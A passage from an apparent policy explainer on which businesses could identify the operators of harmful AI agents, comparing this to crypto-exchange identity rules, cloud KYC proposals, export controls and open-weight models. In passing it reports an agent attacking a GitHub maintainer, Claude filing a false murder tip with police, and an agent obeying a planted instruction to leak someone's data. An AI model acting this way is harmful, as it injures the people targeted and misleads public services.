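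Other exchanges operate from a lax country and serve customers elsewhere. According to FATF, some tell customers to hide their location with a VPN or give false information. Some also open an account at a licensed exchange while posing as an ordinary customer, then run their own customers' trades through it. The licensed exchange has a name for the account but not for the customers trading through it. About a third of the jurisdictions with licensing rules (39 of 114) now require some foreign exchanges to get a licence.

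### Which businesses could identify an agent's operator?

No single business has the position in AI that an exchange has in cryptocurrency. Several have part of the view:

| Business | What it can see | What it usually can't see | Whom it could identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Prompts, answers and the account | What the agent's tools did | The account holder |
| Cloud provider | Who rents a computer and how much they use it | The prompts on that computer | The renter |
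| Chip maker | Who bought the chips | What anyone runs on them | The first buyer |
| Payment firm | Who paid whom, and how much | What the agent did | The payer and the payee |
| Platform the agent acts on | Posts, messages and IP addresses | The model and its instructions | Whoever opened the account |

A vendor that searches its logs can connect an agent's action to an account, but the account may contain little more than an email address and a payment card. Some vendors now ask for more. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring government ID from developers who wanted to use certain models through its API. In February 2026, it added identity checks for people who wanted help with sensitive cybersecurity work.

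Vendors could check the identity of only those customers who want sensitive capabilities, so everyone else could skip the check. This suits capabilities that few people need, such as writing code to exploit a software flaw. It does little to stop romance scammers, who need only friendly conversation, which vendors sell to everyone.

Customers can lawfully remain unknown to a vendor by buying access through another company, such as a platform for automated phone calls. The vendor then knows the platform but not the platform's customer, much as a licensed exchange doesn't know who is behind a foreign exchange's account. Criminals can also steal a key or sign up with false documents, which could leave the vendor with a complete file on a person who doesn't exist. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, which brings together banks, officials and researchers, warned after its October 2026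 summit that AI was defeating the identity checks companies rely on when they open accounts (GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026)).

### What happened to the American plan for cloud providers?

American officials have considered identity checks for customers of cloud providers, which rent out computers, since 2021. On 19 January of that year, President Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to write rules on identifying customers and keeping records (Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues, 2021, *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*). The order was a response to concern about foreign hackers renting American computers.

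The department asked for public comments that September and published a proposed rule in January 2024, with further comments due by 29 April, according to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). By then the plan also covered AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?*, the rule would have required providers to record all customers' identities, verify those of foreign customers, and make sure that foreign resellers had their own identification programmes. It would also have required them to report certain transactions involving large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks.

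The reseller requirement is worth copying because it addresses customers who hide behind another company's account. But i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal's definition of a covered service had no coherent scope, and that the department had given too little guidance on what a "risk-based" identity check would involve. The second complaint is serious for small providers, which might break the rule by checking too little or lose customers by checking too much.

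The proposal appears to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists it as proposed and not enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry based on a copy of the rule from March 2025. The Cloud Security Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, is much weaker. It would let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries but would not require them to, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

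Export controls have produced more checks than the cloud proposal, though for a different purpose. The US government had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier framework for AI chip exports, but Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that officials were applying many of the same customer checks in individual deals. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

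A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip sales. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as much closer scrutiny of sales to data centres that serve other companies.

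To comply, a data centre must find out who owns its large corporate customers, which could help investigators if one of them ran a harmful agent. But the rule concerns nationality and large amounts of computing power, so someone who rents one server for a scam would probably fall outside it.

Chip makers are even further from the agent. They know their first buyer, but chips last for years and owners can resell them. The November rule added licence requirements for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Someone who buys a graphics card in an American shop needs no licence, and the maker may never learn the buyer's name.

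### Payments and platforms

Banks and card companies already check their customers' identities, so a vendor that accepts only card payments gets some of the benefit without collecting documents itself. An investigator with legal authority could trace an account to the card that paid for it, and then to the cardholder's name. Operators can avoid this lawfully by using a free account, where the vendor offers one, or unlawfully by using a stolen card. Payment firms can't tell a harmful agent's subscription from anyone else's, so they can help only after someone has found the account.

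Platforms such as social networks and mail providers, by contrast, can see an agent's messages whatever model wrote them, but may know very little about the sender. GitHub could have required more information from whoever opened the account for the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, and an agent identifier could have supplied some of it. Either measure would have placed a new burden on the many people who use GitHub honestly.

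Some services would defeat their own purpose by checking identities. The Philadelphia police could have avoided Claude's false tip about an unsolved murder if their website had required a passport, but they would also have turned away frightened witnesses. Such services would do better to restrict behaviour, for instance by limiting how many forms one connection can submit.

### Does an open-weight model make the checks pointless?

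An operator who downloads an open-weight model can do without the vendor that trained it. But where the operator runs the model makes a great difference to what investigators can find:

| Where the open-weight model runs | Who has records | What the records can show |
|---|---|---|
| At a company that hosts it for customers | The hosting company | Prompts, answers and the account |
| On a rented cloud computer | The cloud provider | The renter and the amount of use |
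| On the operator's own computer | Only the operator, apart from internet and purchase records | Whatever the operator chose to keep |

Chocron and colleagues count companies that host open-weight models, such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, as vendors that could search for canaries. Checks at these companies would therefore cover many users of open-weight models. Only the third arrangement puts the model entirely outside a company's view, and it requires suitable hardware. The largest models need far more memory than an ordinary home computer has, so many people who want to run them would have to rent computers from a cloud provider.

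Operators who have the hardware may still have to wait for open-weight models to gain the newest abilities. An identity check at a vendor can restrict a new ability only until open-weight models have it.

Suppose the wait is six months. If a vendor releases a model in January that can break into a certain kind of system, and checks the identity of everyone who uses it for that, criminals could expect a comparable open-weight model by July. The checks would give defenders half a year to find and repair the weaknesses first. After that, they would no longer keep the ability from anyone with the hardware to run the open-weight model, and nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

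The wait hardly matters for simpler crimes. A romance scammer doesn't need the best model, and an open-weight model from a year ago may be persuasive enough.

The known cases support Chocron and colleagues' view that many malicious operators still choose hosted models. But vendors can detect misuse by their own customers and not on private computers, so the known cases would skew towards hosted models even if most criminals had switched to running their own. FATF warns that running open-weight models on their own hardware may help criminals avoid commercial safeguards and automate fraud, but it doesn't estimate how many do this.

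### Is a private model like a self-held wallet?

Both a self-held wallet and a model on a private computer let someone avoid the company that would have checked their identity. For wallets, FATF's answer is to make exchanges look more closely at transfers that come from them or go to them. This works because most thieves need an exchange sooner or later. An agent's operator may not need anything later, depending on the harm:

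| What an agent on a private model does | Does the operator need a later step? | Who might still identify the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Steals cryptocurrency | Yes, to turn it into ordinary money | An exchange |
| Runs a romance scam | Yes, the victim has to pay | The bank or exchange that receives the money |
| Wipes a company's database | No | An internet or hosting provider |
| Harasses a critic | No | The platform that carried the messages |

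The comparison with exchanges works well for theft and fraud. Banks and exchanges already check identities whichever model the criminal used, so better enforcement of the travel rule may do more to catch these operators than a new check on AI. The comparison fails for sabotage and harassment, where investigators have to rely on records from the companies that carried the agent's traffic. A careful operator can make those records less useful by using a VPN or somebody else's computer, as George did with Karen's.

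Another reason private models are harder to investigate than self-held wallets is that an operator can delete a model's prompts within hours of use, whereas stolen coins stay visible on the public ledger.

### What would the checks cost?

The experience of banks and exchanges doesn't show that identity checks are worth the money. GCFFC puts the finance industry's compliance spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while recorded confiscations remain small. The checks can also deter criminals and help police make arrests, but nobody measures how much crime they prevent. If a government extended the checks to AI without measuring their effect, it wouldn't know whether they worked there either.

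Some honest people can't pass an identity check, perhaps because they have no passport or have one from a country the company doesn't accept. Companies may also turn away customers who could pass, because refusing them is cheaper than investigating them. GCFFC blames legal uncertainty for this practice, known as de-risking. A vendor unsure of its duties might refuse every customer from a particular country, or every independent security researcher, since researchers ask for the same help with software flaws as attackers do.

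A company that collects identity documents must protect them. Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support staff to copy customers' details, including images of identity documents. A similar leak at an AI vendor could be worse if the thieves also got people's conversations, because they could then link real names to medical questions and business plans. The vendor could reduce this risk by having a separate company check the documents and report only whether the customer had passed. That company could keep customers' names in case a court requested them, but it would then be a target for thieves itself.

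Identity checks would also give more power to a few companies. Most widely used agents run on models from three vendors, so anyone all three rejected would lose access to most of those agents. Like the holder of a wrongly frozen stablecoin, that person might have to persuade a company to reverse its own decision. A law requiring checks could at least require the vendor to give reasons for a rejection and offer an appeal to someone outside the company.

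Strict identity checks could reduce what investigators can see. A law firm or a journalist who didn't want a vendor to link prompts to a verified name could lawfully move to an open-weight model on a private computer. If their agent later followed a planted instruction and sent a stranger's data to a criminal, investigators would have no vendor log to search.
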